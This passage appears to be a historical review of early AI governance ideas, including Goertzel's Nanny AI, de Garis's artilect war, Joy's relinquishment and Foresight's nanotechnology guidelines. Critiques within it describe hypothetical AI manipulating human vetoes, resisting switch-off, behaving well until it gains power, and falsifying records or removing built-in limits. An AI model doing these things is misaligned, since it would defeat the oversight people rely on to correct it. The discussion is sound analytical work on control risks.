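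In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Goertzel (2012) connected the idea to an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had suggested that if no singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is a "motivational defeater", meaning that humanity, or a human-level AI, would at some point abandon the effort to create anything dramatically more intelligent. Goertzel offered the Nanny as one plausible way for that to happen.

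A civilization can choose not to build superintelligence, but a small group that disagrees or a later generation can still build it. A Nanny would bind them all to a choice that somebody made once. Goertzel's 2012 paper also considered a Nanny that would hold off the singularity forever, although his fifth premise had counted a permanent delay as undesirable.

### The "AGI Sputnik"

Goertzel argued for a machine partly because he had a low opinion of governments. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) explained why they thought a ban on AGI research was very unlikely. They divided the future into the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, named after the Soviet satellite of 1957, when an achievement would convince the public and policymakers that useful, human-level AGI was possible fairly soon.

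Before that moment, Goertzel and Pitt argued, legislators would have to ban something they could not define. A workshop of a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to design tests for progress toward AGI and reached no definitive conclusion, so a law could hardly specify how intelligent a call-center chatbot or a house-cleaning robot could become before it was illegal. Goertzel and Pitt also thought ordinary AI was too useful to give up. They could not imagine the US government forcing people to go back from Google to the AltaVista search engine of 1997, or Wall Street abandoning its trading programs while foreign competitors kept theirs.

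Goertzel and Pitt argued that an AGI Sputnik would make both the dangers and the benefits of AGI obvious, so some countries might ban the research while others eagerly pursued it. Diplomats would negotiate slowly during a technological revolution, and any agreement would be hard to verify because AI projects, unlike nuclear tests, cannot be detected from far away. Governments might have time to create treaties like those on nuclear weapons only if researchers ran into severe technical obstacles after the Sputnik moment. Goertzel and Pitt also warned that a ban that countries systematically broke could be worse than none, because it would move research to "rogue nations" that cared less about ethics.

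This argument works better against banning AGI than against regulating it. Hibbard's rule used a computing threshold, so nobody would have needed to define where AGI began, and the EU's AI Act avoids the problem in much the same way. Goertzel and Pitt mentioned Hibbard's proposal but only asked whether regulation would drive research abroad or underground. Their pessimism about treaties has held up better. Fourteen years later, in *Work Must Begin Today on Forging International Agreements on Global Governance*, Glenn (2026) was still urging governments to start work on agreements about AGI.

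The same pessimism weakens the case for the Nanny. Goertzel accepted that installing one would require something like a world government. He thought this could happen if the most powerful governments cooperated far more closely than they did, or if one party built the Nanny and installed it without asking anyone. He expected cooperation to become much easier once world leaders understood the risks. Yet within about six months he and Pitt were predicting that a dramatic demonstration of AGI would set countries racing against one another. If they were right, governments probably wouldn't cooperate to install the Nanny, which leaves only the option of one party seizing control of the world to do it.

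### Would a safe Nanny be easier to build?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute disputed the fourth premise in a 2012 book chapter, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. According to GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they argued that anyone programming a safe Nanny would have to solve most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI. If so, the Nanny is a poor way to gain time, because anyone who could build it safely could nearly build a Friendly AI.

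LessWrong users had already discussed this in August 2011. Althaus (2011), in *LINK*, posted extracts from Goertzel's article and asked whether people who could create a Nanny could probably also create a full Friendly AI. Vladimir Nesov, whose comment received the most votes, thought the Nanny seemed even harder, because its builders faced the usual difficulties and also had to get one specific wish right. Another commenter argued that anyone who could program the right goals into a machine above human level had presumably already worked out how to state human values.

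Goertzel had heard this objection before and found it "wholly implausible". Unlike a Friendly AI, a Nanny would not keep rewriting its own code, so its designers could avoid what he considered the worst part of the problem. The remaining work was a very large and very difficult project in science and engineering, and he thought a determined effort might finish it in a couple of decades.

A LessWrong user called jimrandomh gave the most careful response. He saw some merit in the idea, and thought a temporary ban on self-improvement would probably be a good safeguard while developers tested an AI. But he thought capping an AI's intelligence and then giving it control of the world would leave most of the original difficulty in place. An AI's goals can drift even if its code never changes, because the world changes and so do the concepts the AI uses to describe it. For example, a Nanny told to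 end involuntary human death might have to decide, a century later, whether a copy of someone's mind was a human being.

He also found loopholes in the veto. Whether people object to a plan depends heavily on how it is presented, and the Nanny would be the one presenting it. It could split an objectionable plan into steps that each looked harmless, or choose actions too complicated for anyone to understand. People might also come to trust it so much that they objected to nothing. The openness to correction had a similar flaw, because a machine that accepts good corrections may also accept bad ones. jimrandomh suggested that it might work if the Nanny listened only to a few exceptionally good thinkers, provided they kept their sanity and values as they aged.

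Goertzel admitted that specifying the goals was hard and had no perfect solution. He had included openness to correction as a goal for this reason, but conceded that the Nanny might misinterpret that goal too. He advised people to get a feel for how it behaved before they gave it much power. This is sensible, but the Singularity Institute had warned that an unsafe AI might behave well only until it had that power.

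Goertzel was more confident that the Nanny would not turn against people for reasons of its own. He wrote that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, and that a machine with fixed goals has no reason to become greedy. Critics cited Steve Omohundro's work on "basic AI drives", which argued that advanced AIs will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their goals. Goertzel replied that Omohundro's arguments were mainly evolutionary and applied to AIs competing with rough equals, whereas the Nanny would have none. This reply misses part of the worry, because resources and self-protection help with almost any goal, whether or not there are competitors. Goertzel had also explicitly told the Nanny to block technologies that threatened its work, which would include a device for switching it off.

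Will Newsome, another LessWrong user, suggested that people on LessWrong thought of an AGI as a program that would pursue its instructions literally, while Goertzel imagined something partly like a person. It makes some sense to tell a person to be "open-minded" and expect roughly the right behavior, but a programmer would have to define the word for a program.

A Nanny AI would probably face most of the problems Muehlhauser and Salamon raised, but not all of them. It would not need goals that survive endless self-improvement, a problem that made up a large part of the Singularity Institute's research program. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ben Goertzel interviews Michael Anissimov* accepted this point but agreed with Anissimov, a critic from the institute, that Goertzel was too sure he could design a Nanny that worked. The builders would still need to state what people want and keep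 control of a machine that could outwit them, and they would have to get both right before giving it control of the world.

### Who would control it, and would it leave?

Critics asked Goertzel whether the developers might secretly program the Nanny to obey only them. He replied that other people who suspected this would probably capture and torture the developers to get the password, so the developers had a good reason not to try. But that threat gives them at least as much reason to hide the password as to leave it out, and people who commanded the world's robots would be hard to capture. His other suggestion, an open and democratic international project, was better because it would let outsiders inspect the code, but it would need the cooperation that he and Pitt thought unlikely.

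Goertzel mostly treated surveillance as a technical question. He recommended David Brin's *The Transparent Society* to people who thought the cameras and sensors would be too hard to build. The book argued that everyone would soon be able to see what everyone else was doing, but surveillance under a Nanny would be much less mutual. Goertzel agreed with those who found the idea odious, but asked them for a less odious alternative that was at least moderately realistic. One reader of his article replied that dreams of "superhuman patriarchs" legitimize existing structures of oppression.

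The Friendly AI plan has a similar political problem, which its supporters discussed less openly than Goertzel, who told people that his machine would police the world. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, observed that AI safety researchers often assume the first superintelligence will prevent others from appearing. They noted that an American AI's attempt to stop a Chinese one could be an act of war, and that a rival expecting such an attempt might launch a nuclear strike first.

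The promise that the Nanny would step aside also raised doubts. On LessWrong, Richard Kennaway compared it to the British income tax, which Parliament introduced as a temporary measure in 1842 and has renewed every year since. jimrandomh saw a contradiction in the design. The Nanny must block technologies that threaten its work, but its more intelligent replacement would be such a technology, and somebody would have to build and test prototypes. Carl Shulman suggested that the rule should probably cover only unauthorized or unsupervised research. That would remove the contradiction, but the Nanny would then have to decide who may work on its successor.

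A fixed deadline is also a poor test of whether people are ready. If researchers learned to build a safe superintelligence after 20 years, they might have to wait another 180. Goertzel thought this would be no great hardship because the Nanny would keep everyone alive and comfortable. If they still hadn't learned after 200 years, he proposed launching the Nanny again, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. Kennaway could reasonably have said that this was his point. Goertzel's only answer was "Oops" if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the Nanny took over.

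### Police instead of a nanny

Turchin and colleagues tried to keep the Nanny's function while making the machine less intelligent. They described four versions:

1. A surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI.
2. A large AI built by an international project, which relies on stored knowledge more than on flexible reasoning. An "AI king", a human mind copied onto fast hardware, could fill the same role.
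3. "AI police", a network of narrow AIs that look for self-improving AIs and other dangers.
4. Goertzel's original Nanny.

They agreed with Muehlhauser and Salamon about the fourth, which they thought would be as hard to control as any other strong AI. A weaker system might be strong enough to police research but still weak enough for humans to manage. One of the LessWrong commenters had seen this possibility in 2011, remarking that anyone with all those robots and automated systems would need only mildly intelligent software to do a lot of good. James Hughes had proposed something similar in a 2007 talk, whose abstract is on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He wanted governments and security firms to develop detectors and countermeasures for machine minds, building on the networks that already responded to computer viruses.

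The narrow versions avoid much of the first objection. A program that flags suspicious computing centers does not need a theory of human values and has no long-term plans of its own. If it makes a mistake, its operators can correct it or turn it off.

The AI police avoid this problem by leaving the hard decisions to people. Somebody must tell them what to look for, and Goertzel and Pitt had argued that no rule could clearly separate ordinary AI from work that leads to AGI. Somebody must also command the system, and a worldwide surveillance network that obeys its operators is what people feared when they asked about Goertzel's secret password. The AI police are therefore closer to Hibbard's inspectors with better equipment, and governments would have to agree to them first.

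Turchin and colleagues thought a world government was unlikely to form peacefully under current conditions. They thought that might change after a disaster, such as a computer virus with some machine intelligence wrecking infrastructure across the world, or that one country might gain an overwhelming military advantage. They noted that even a narrow AI that could calculate nuclear war scenarios well enough might let a nuclear power strike without much fear of retaliation. A plan that relied on such an advantage could cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

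They suggested building their second version from many opaque neural networks, which would keep it from improving itself. This reasoning has held up poorly. Goertzel himself now writes that each generation of AI coding agents helps to build the next, and those agents run on large neural networks that nobody fully understands. Opacity has turned out to hinder human inspection more than AI-assisted development.

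Few people who compared proposals favored the Nanny. The survey of responses to AGI risk by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which Yampolskiy (2015) posted on his blog, did not include it among the five approaches it highlighted as promising for the medium term: regulation, merging with machines, confining AGIs, building AIs that only answer questions, and giving AGIs deliberate motivational weaknesses.

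### Goertzel's position in 2026

Goertzel's 2026 essay on how to survive AI that improves itself, *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, does not mention the Nanny, and most of its argument counts against the idea. Goertzel objects to Anthropic's proposal that AI companies preserve the option of a verified pause. He argues that verification works only if advanced AI needs huge, easily identified computing centers, or under an "extreme global fascist regime". He also quotes Anthropic's admission that arms-control agreements took decades to build and that "we don't have that long", which is close to what he and Pitt wrote in 2012.

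Goertzel's alternative is Hyperon, an AGI system that he and his colleagues are building to run on ordinary computers around the world with no central owner. He expects many independent participants to watch for dangers and fix them, somewhat as an immune system does. He also expects that anyone who copied the code would fall behind, because the copy would lack the network's shared knowledge and coordination. He has an interest in this conclusion, since he has spent years on the project. He made the same case for decentralization to programmers in SoCal Linux Expo's *The Path to Robust deAGI*, and argued for building AGI faster in a debate that Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*.

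Goertzel acknowledges that the danger that led him to consider the Nanny remains. He describes a group that uses an AGI one-tenth as capable as the global network to design a bioweapon, then waits in a bunker while most of humanity dies. The network would have to catch every such group before it released a pathogen, because even the fastest response could not recall one afterward. In 2011 Goertzel thought such a threat might justify a machine that watched everyone. He now lists a global surveillance regime among the "extreme hypothetical cases" in which secrecy might offer robust protection, and does not recommend it.

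## Should the public decide whether such machines are built at all?

Hibbard wanted governments to regulate superintelligent machines and Goertzel wanted a weaker machine to hold them back, but both expected somebody to build them eventually. Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who was trying to build artificial brains, wanted humanity to decide first whether to build superintelligent machines, and Bill Joy wanted humanity to decide not to.

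In *What If AI Succeeds?*, published in *AI Magazine*, de Garis (1989) predicted that within two human generations computers would have as many artificial neurons as the human brain, and AI researchers would learn to use them in brainlike ways. He expected the main question in world politics to become whether humans or machines should be the dominant species. He called for a world conference on this "artilect debate", which he later came to believe would end in a war that killed billions.

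### Why de Garis expected a war

In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, De Garis (1990) compared AI researchers with the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, very few of whom had thought hard about what splitting the uranium atom would mean for humanity. He accepted that people would build fairly intelligent machines that stayed obedient, but he worried about a "Darwinian artilect", which would try out changes to its own design and keep the ones it considered improvements.

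A machine that changes its own design needs a standard for judging the changes. Its highest rules have no rule above them, so once it starts changing those, it has nothing to judge the changes by. De Garis suspected that the only standard available would be survival, as in biology. Designers could give the first artilect a moral code, but after it had run enough experiments on itself, nobody could be sure that it still cared about people.

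De Garis's view conflicts with Yudkowsky's Gandhi example, in which a machine that foresees how a change would affect its goals has a reason to refuse it. De Garis's argument is stronger if the machine can't foresee the effects of its changes. He thought brains were too complicated to design and expected artilects to be produced by artificial evolution, so he never seriously considered a superintelligence that was reliably safe. In his view, humanity could either build artilects and risk extinction or not build them.

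He called the people who would take the risk Cosmists and those who would stop them Terrans. A third camp, the Cyborgs, would try to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains.

In a draft of *The Artilect War*, the book he published in 2005, de Garis (2001) explained why he thought Cosmists and Terrans could not compromise. A Cosmist thinks one artilect is worth a trillion trillion human beings, so freezing evolution at the human level would be a "cosmic tragedy". He asked readers to imagine a powerful alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters all the bacteria so that they can never evolve into anything larger. The bacteria would be better off, since larger creatures went on to eat them in enormous numbers, but Beethoven would never exist. A Terran thinks that killing a few million Cosmists is justified if it saves billions of people.

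De Garis, in *The Artilect War*, a conference paper of 2008 with the same title as the book, described how the war would come about:

1. Artificial brains become the world's largest industry, while the United States and China compete to build smarter robot soldiers.
2. Household robots come closer to human intelligence every year. People become alarmed, and political parties form around the three positions.
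3. Assassins kill the heads of brain-building companies, and saboteurs burn robot factories.
4. The Terrans realize that they could never defeat finished artilects, so they have to strike first. They seize control of the world government and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs.
5. The Cosmists, who have been expecting this, fight back with late twenty-first-century weapons, and billions of people die.

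De Garis based his death toll on a graph of major wars, which showed 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. If deaths keep multiplying at their average rate between 1815 and 1945, a world war in 2090 would kill between 4 billion and 17 billion people. The upper figure is about twice the number now alive. Three wars are a poor basis for a trend, and a trend in how deadly wars are gives no reason to expect another war. But weapons at the end of this century could plausibly kill billions, so the forecast doesn't depend much on the graph.

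The weakest step in de Garis's argument is the one from divided opinion to organized, armed camps. His main evidence for it was a show of hands at the end of his talks, when he asked the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe it out. He had expected about 10 percent to vote yes, but usually between 40 and 60 percent did. These audiences had chosen to attend a lecture on artilects and had just heard one. They could vote only yes or no, with no option to wait, or to build artilects only if someone proved them safe.

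He also reported that most of these people were "highly ambivalent", as he was himself, and expected the even split to make the conflict more bitter. It seems at least as likely to make it less bitter, since people who are torn over a question don't usually start killing those who decide the other way.

De Garis's own account of the military race also points to a different war. If the American and Chinese defense ministries are both determined to build artilects, as he predicted, both governments are on the Cosmist side. They might well fight over who builds one first, but the Terrans would then be rebels in both countries. He avoided this problem by supposing that a world government would probably exist by mid-century and that the Terrans could take it over. In 1990 he had wanted a "skeleton world government" because only a world state could enforce a ban. He did not explain why a government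 powerful enough to carry out a global purge would fail to settle the matter peacefully first.

### What he wanted people to do

De Garis wrote in the 2001 draft, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist." He had avoided taking a side for about ten years, until his friends accused him of hypocrisy for telling humanity to choose when he would not. He described himself as privately Cosmist and publicly Terran, because he wanted to warn people while they could still stop the Cosmists, if a majority chose to.

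He thought it was too early to stop. He believed that machines near the human level were decades away, and that for the next 30 or 40 years robots would mainly free people from boring and dangerous work. He thought humanity should use those years to debate the question, and be ready to decide once artificial brains threatened to become much smarter than people. Meanwhile he continued his research, and in 2008 he was directing the "China-Brain Project", a four-year effort to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved neural-network modules.

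De Garis's timing undermines his plan. He wanted humanity to decide at roughly the point when the industry had become the world's largest and had armies behind it, and he himself argued that it would be almost impossible to stop by then. A vote held earlier would be easier to enforce, but fewer people would take the question seriously.

He also said very little about how humanity would decide. Besides the 1989 conference, he asked for a public debate and, by 2008, for philosophers to found a field of "artilect ethics". He did not say who would vote, how large a majority they would need or what would happen to a country that ignored the result. In Washington, Congressman Brad Sherman called for a pause to make such a decision, but few politicians took up the idea.

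In 1990 de Garis considered a compromise in which spaceships would take the Cosmists to a distant planet, where they could build their artilects and suffer the consequences. He doubted that Terran politicians would accept this, because the artilects might come back.

### How others answered him

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, discussed the forecast on the Extropians list, a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, compared it with the views of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also expected intelligent machines to leave for space, but thought they would leave Earth alone for some time. In de Garis's forecast, the Terrans would pursue the Cosmists and try to destroy them. Finney did not take a side. He noted that de Garis was working on a brain of a million neurons and remarked, "Sounds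 like he's got a ways to go before his machines take over." De Garis later estimated that the human brain has a hundred thousand times as many neurons.

*Why robots won't rule the world* (Malcolm, 2000) collected arguments against the idea that superintelligent machines would replace humans. Chris Malcolm, a roboticist at Edinburgh University, was surprised that so many well-educated people took the idea seriously, and he wanted to explain why it was silly. If he was right, the public had nothing to decide, but nobody could be sure of that in 2000. De Garis's case for holding the debate required only a reasonable chance that such machines were possible.

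According to Geraci's *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who had electronics implanted in his own arm, believed that all humans would become cyborgs. This would avoid the conflict, because nobody would be left for the machines to dominate. De Garis had called this kind of argument naive, because it would work only if all of humanity changed at the same rate. He thought a computer the size of a grain of sugar could have trillions of times the capacity of a human brain, so anyone who added one would be an artilect in disguise, and Terrans would become more paranoid when they could no longer tell who was human.

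He was right that people would not all change together. But in his example, someone becomes trillions of times more capable in a single step. If people added small improvements over several generations, it would be hard to say where a Terran should draw the line, and many Terrans would probably have a few implants themselves.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, was more interested in where these ideas came from. He argued that popular books on AI by Moravec, Kurzweil and others repeat the pattern of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which the body is a prison, history moves inevitably toward a transformation, and purified minds then live forever in a new world. He counted de Garis as a supporting author, citing de Garis's suggestion that the rise of supremely intelligent machines may be built into the laws of physics.

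This describes the Cosmists well, since de Garis himself called Cosmism a "scientist's religion". It fits his forecast less well, because an apocalypse usually saves the faithful, while the artilects might exterminate the people who built them. It also doesn't show that de Garis was wrong. Geraci set aside whether such predictions were accurate because he cared about their influence on research funding and public opinion.

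Geraci's comparison with Japan is more of a problem for the forecast. He described Shinto priests performing rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and argued that Japanese religious traditions had made it easier for people to welcome robots into public life. If attitudes to intelligent machines depend this much on local culture, people are unlikely to divide into the same two camps everywhere.

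### Joy's alternative

De Garis could not find a realistic way to avoid the war, but Joy thought he had one, which he presented in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay published in *Wired* in April 2000. Dixon (2000, in *Manifest Technology*) reported for a New Jersey newspaper on Joy's warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy especially feared things that could copy themselves, because a single mistake or attack could then spread without limit.

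Joy called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the knowledge behind them. His main precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. Treaties banning biological and chemical weapons came later.

Joy saw that someone would have to check for cheating. Inspectors would need access to laboratories and computer networks on a scale that no treaty had attempted, and most of the work would belong to companies with trade secrets to protect. He suggested giving these companies new forms of legal protection for their intellectual property in return for openness. He admitted that people would strongly resist the loss of privacy and freedom.

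He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, and to report violations even at great personal sacrifice. Informers would help inspectors, much as Hibbard later hoped they would help the police.

Joy's precedent supports only part of this. Governments did renounce biological weapons, but the 1972 treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons program after signing it. John McGinnis, the law professor who wanted governments to fund safe AI, later objected that governments could pressure scientists into breaking the oath. Scientists may also knowingly continue dangerous work, as de Garis did. He believed that his line of work might lead to billions of deaths, but he kept doing it because it filled him with "religious awe".

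### Would a ban only help someone else?

Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers, which he had helped bring to Joy's attention, but disputed in *Promise and Peril* how much technology people could give up. He argued that governments could not cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because it came from efforts throughout industry to make things smaller. He also argued that giving up whole fields would mean telling cancer patients that their treatments were canceled, and would be "economic suicide" for any country that tried it. He expected the work to continue underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise.

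In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop progress in all these fields, and that even this would probably fail. Joy had already partly conceded this when he wrote about lost privacy, although inspecting laboratories falls far short of totalitarian rule.

Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, combined with regulators, ethical guidelines and computer-assisted surveillance. For example, he supported a proposal that nanotechnologists give up machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. He gave no equivalent for AI, where it is much harder to say what to give up because companies want software that can improve software, whereas nobody wants nanobots that reproduce in the wild.

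He took some comfort from computer viruses. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but defenses had evolved, and he put the damage at less than 0.1 percent of the benefits of computers. He expected a far more intense response to anything that could kill on a large scale. But virus defenses improved because people survived thousands of attacks and learned from them, and people might not get a second chance if a superintelligence escaped their control.

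Seven years earlier, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge had made a more general argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He claimed that if superhuman intelligence was possible, it would be created even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that passing laws against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

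Vinge thought competition would defeat milder controls as well. He expected that any built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competitors would choose the dangerous version. If so, a regulator like Hibbard's would face the same difficulty as a ban. Vinge thought people could still influence how the change began, and he recommended more work on combining human and machine intelligence, which is close to what de Garis's Cyborgs wanted.

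His argument works well against a ban by a single country. It is weaker against an agreement among all the governments that could build the machine, because there may be no one else left to build it. Whether anyone is left depends on how much the machine costs and how easily its builders could hide. The argument also assumes that whoever builds the machine gets to use it. Competition therefore makes a ban hopeless mainly when governments fear a rival's machine more than their own. A government that expected a superintelligence to destroy its makers would gain nothing by building one first, and would have good reason to help stop everyone else.

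### Are there two camps now?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Requiring public support would give the public much the same say that de Garis wanted it to have.

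The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and political opposites such as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. They don't seem much like de Garis's Terrans. He expected new parties to form around the question, but people from both major American parties signed the statement.

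The institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favored fast development without regulation. The institute wants a prohibition, and its survey asked a different question from de Garis's, so the two results are hard to compare directly. Still, the split was far from even, and de Garis's first guess that 10 percent of people would be Cosmists looks more accurate than the responses he got from his audiences.

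Many of the 64 percent would presumably accept superintelligence if it were safe, so they are neither Terrans nor Cosmists. Cosmists are also rare among the leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI. These leaders generally promise cures and prosperity for humans, and do not argue that a superior machine would be worth our extinction. Several have also warned about the danger. Amodei called for pacing the frontier while his company continued to build more powerful systems, an ambivalence de Garis would recognize.

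De Garis was more successful at predicting the pressures on governments. In 2001 he expected rivalry between the United States and China to keep both from stopping development, and American controls on chip exports are part of that rivalry. He placed the war in the second half of the century, so opinion in the 2020s can't refute that prediction. But most people who want to stop superintelligence today would allow it under some conditions, and his war requires Terrans who would not.

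## What did early AI governance take from nanotechnology?

Joy's essay warned about nanotechnology as well as intelligent machines. By the time it appeared, nanotechnologists had already drafted safety rules for devices that nobody could yet build. People worried about AI faced much the same problem, and they could take from nanotechnology a voluntary code to imitate and an early argument for arms control. An American nanotechnology law later included a clause about superhuman AI.

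"Molecular nanotechnology" means building things atom by atom with machines the size of large molecules. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). A single machine could make almost nothing useful, so Drexler expected the machines to begin by building copies of themselves. He imagined a machine that copies itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be more than 68 billion of them. If such machines escaped and could use plants and soil as raw material, they might consume everything alive, which is the grey goo scenario that Hibbard mentioned.

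### Rules for machines that copy themselves

Drexler and Christine Peterson had founded the Foresight Institute, a non-profit in California, to prepare the public for nanotechnology. A workshop in February 1999 produced the first draft of the *Foresight Guidelines on Molecular Nanotechnology*. The most important rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Several other rules described ways to achieve this, such as making each machine depend on a "vitamin" that does not exist in nature.

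The voluntary guidelines suggested cheaper insurance for companies that certified their compliance, and called for developers to share the most powerful tools only with others who accepted the rules. Peterson later told Congress that the early rules for biotechnology had inspired the guidelines. Genetic engineers had proposed limits on their own experiments in the 1970s. She said those limits had gradually become requirements, and she expected the same to happen to nanotechnology's voluntary drafts.

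Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002, proposed stricter controls in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003). One closely guarded international program would develop the technology first, then distribute tamper-resistant tabletop factories that could make only approved products. Hibbard proposed similar built-in controls for computer chips that year.

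Phoenix and Drexler also changed the debate about accidents. They argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004) that a factory doesn't need free-roaming replicators, because its tiny machines can stay fixed in place and work only inside it. Grey goo would exist only if an engineer built it on purpose. That made deliberate abuse the main worry, and the Foresight rules were much less useful against people who intended to break them.

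The Singularity Institute published *Guidelines on Friendly AI* in 2001. Like Foresight's nanotechnology guidelines, these were voluntary design rules from a small non-profit for a technology that did not exist, but the two documents had little content in common. Foresight wanted to keep machines dependent, traceable and contained. The Singularity Institute mostly described how an AI should organize its goals, with Friendliness at the top and everything else valuable only as a means to it. Its closest equivalent to a Foresight rule was "controlled ascent", under which an AI that suddenly began improving very fast would slow down until its programmers caught up.

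This resemblance isn't enough to show that the institute used Foresight's document as its model, because both groups could have taken the idea of a voluntary code from the genetic engineers.

Applying the Foresight rules to AI shows why a direct copy would have been weak.

| Foresight rule | What it prevents | Difficulty with an advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| No copying in an uncontrolled environment | Escape into nature | The equivalent environment is the internet, where ordinary computers may be enough to run a copy |
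| Dependence on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" | Survival after an escape | The AI might obtain or replace whatever it depends on |
| Encrypted blueprints that any copying error scrambles | Evolution through random mutation | An AI that rewrites its own code does so deliberately |
| Records of each replication | Untraceable copies | The AI might falsify the records |
| Built-in expiry dates | Machines that outlast their purpose | The AI might remove the date |

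The Foresight rules suit a mindless machine that makes random mistakes. They would still help with a simple program that spreads by accident, but an intelligent machine could look for ways around them.

### One security problem

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, was more worried about governments. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which he presented at a Foresight conference, contains the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence", several years before AI researchers independently adopted the term.

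Gubrud defined the phrase by what such systems could do. They would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and replace people in essentially any industrial or military job that needed human intelligence. They would not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. This definition suited his subject, since a machine could be useful for planning a battle whether or not it had feelings.

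He treated AI and nanotechnology as one problem because each removes a limit on the other. Factories that build more factories could multiply a country's weapons very quickly, but people would still have to design, run and command everything they made. Machines with general intelligence could do that work. A country that had both could arm itself without waiting to train people or build up an industry.

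Gubrud thought an arms race between countries that could repeatedly double their production would be unstable. A small lead might soon become overwhelming, so each side would have a reason to strike before it fell behind. He wanted governments to agree on limits before the race began, and ultimately to replace separately armed states with a common security system.

In Gubrud's argument, the war would happen even if every AI followed its orders perfectly. Yudkowsky and colleagues worried mainly about a machine with the wrong goals, which a technical solution might fix, but no improvement in an AI's goals would solve Gubrud's problem if rival governments chose those goals. He had much less to offer on how to get governments to give up their separate armies. He later took part in the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, a narrower demand.

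### The hearing of April 2003

On April 9, 2003, the US House Committee on Science discussed the dangers of nanotechnology before voting on a bill to fund research (transcript in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). As introduced, the bill provided for research on "societal and ethical concerns" but did not mention AI. The committee's background paper cited Joy's essay and *Prey*, Michael Crichton's novel about a swarm of intelligent nanorobots. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said he did not share the fear of grey goo.

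Four witnesses testified:

- Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had argued with Joy about relinquishment.
- Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a center at Rice University that studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment.
- Langdon Winner, a political theorist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute.
- Christine Peterson, the president of the Foresight Institute.

Kurzweil repeated his comparison with computer viruses and pointed out that the software industry had contained them without regulation or professional licenses. Winner objected that viruses stay inside computer systems, while the products of nanotechnology would enter people's bodies and the biosphere. He wanted researchers to test new materials on a small scale first, so they could still reverse any harm. His objection is weaker for AI that runs hospitals or aircraft, and Kurzweil noted in his written testimony that software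 already monitored patients and landed planes.

Colvin wanted the money to go to research on materials people already used. Very little was known, for example, about the long-term effects of the nanoscale particles in cosmetics. She said the government's program did not list self-replicating machines among its goals, and that most academic nanotechnologists saw substantial problems with the idea. Peterson agreed that research on existing materials needed more money, but said she had not found a substantive technical argument against molecular manufacturing in 20 years of looking. She asked for a panel of unbiased physicists to settle the matter.

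Brad Sherman, a Democrat from California, brought up machine intelligence. He called intelligence "the most explosive thing in the universe" because it had given humans nuclear fusion. He compared people's first meeting with a superior intelligence to the Neanderthals' meeting with Cro-Magnons, and wondered whether the newcomer would be our child or our competitor. He also described the Iraq war, then under way, as a technology control project, and said that anyone who thought it foolish to control science should talk to the soldiers doing it.

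Sherman then asked each witness how long nanotechnology would take to produce an intelligence beyond any known human's. He told them to choose a number large enough that nobody would hold them to it. Kurzweil said 26 years, which would be 2029. Colvin said 45, though she later told the committee that it was very difficult to predict accurately that far ahead. Peterson said 25 to 30 and was surprised that the question had come up.

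Winner answered, "I hope never." He thought the public would be deeply distressed to learn of a plan to create a successor to the human species, and asked why public money should pay for it. Kurzweil replied that the technology would enhance humans rather than replace them, and mentioned people with Parkinson's disease who already had computers in their brains. Neither Kurzweil nor Colvin discussed how to control a machine separate from people and more intelligent than them.

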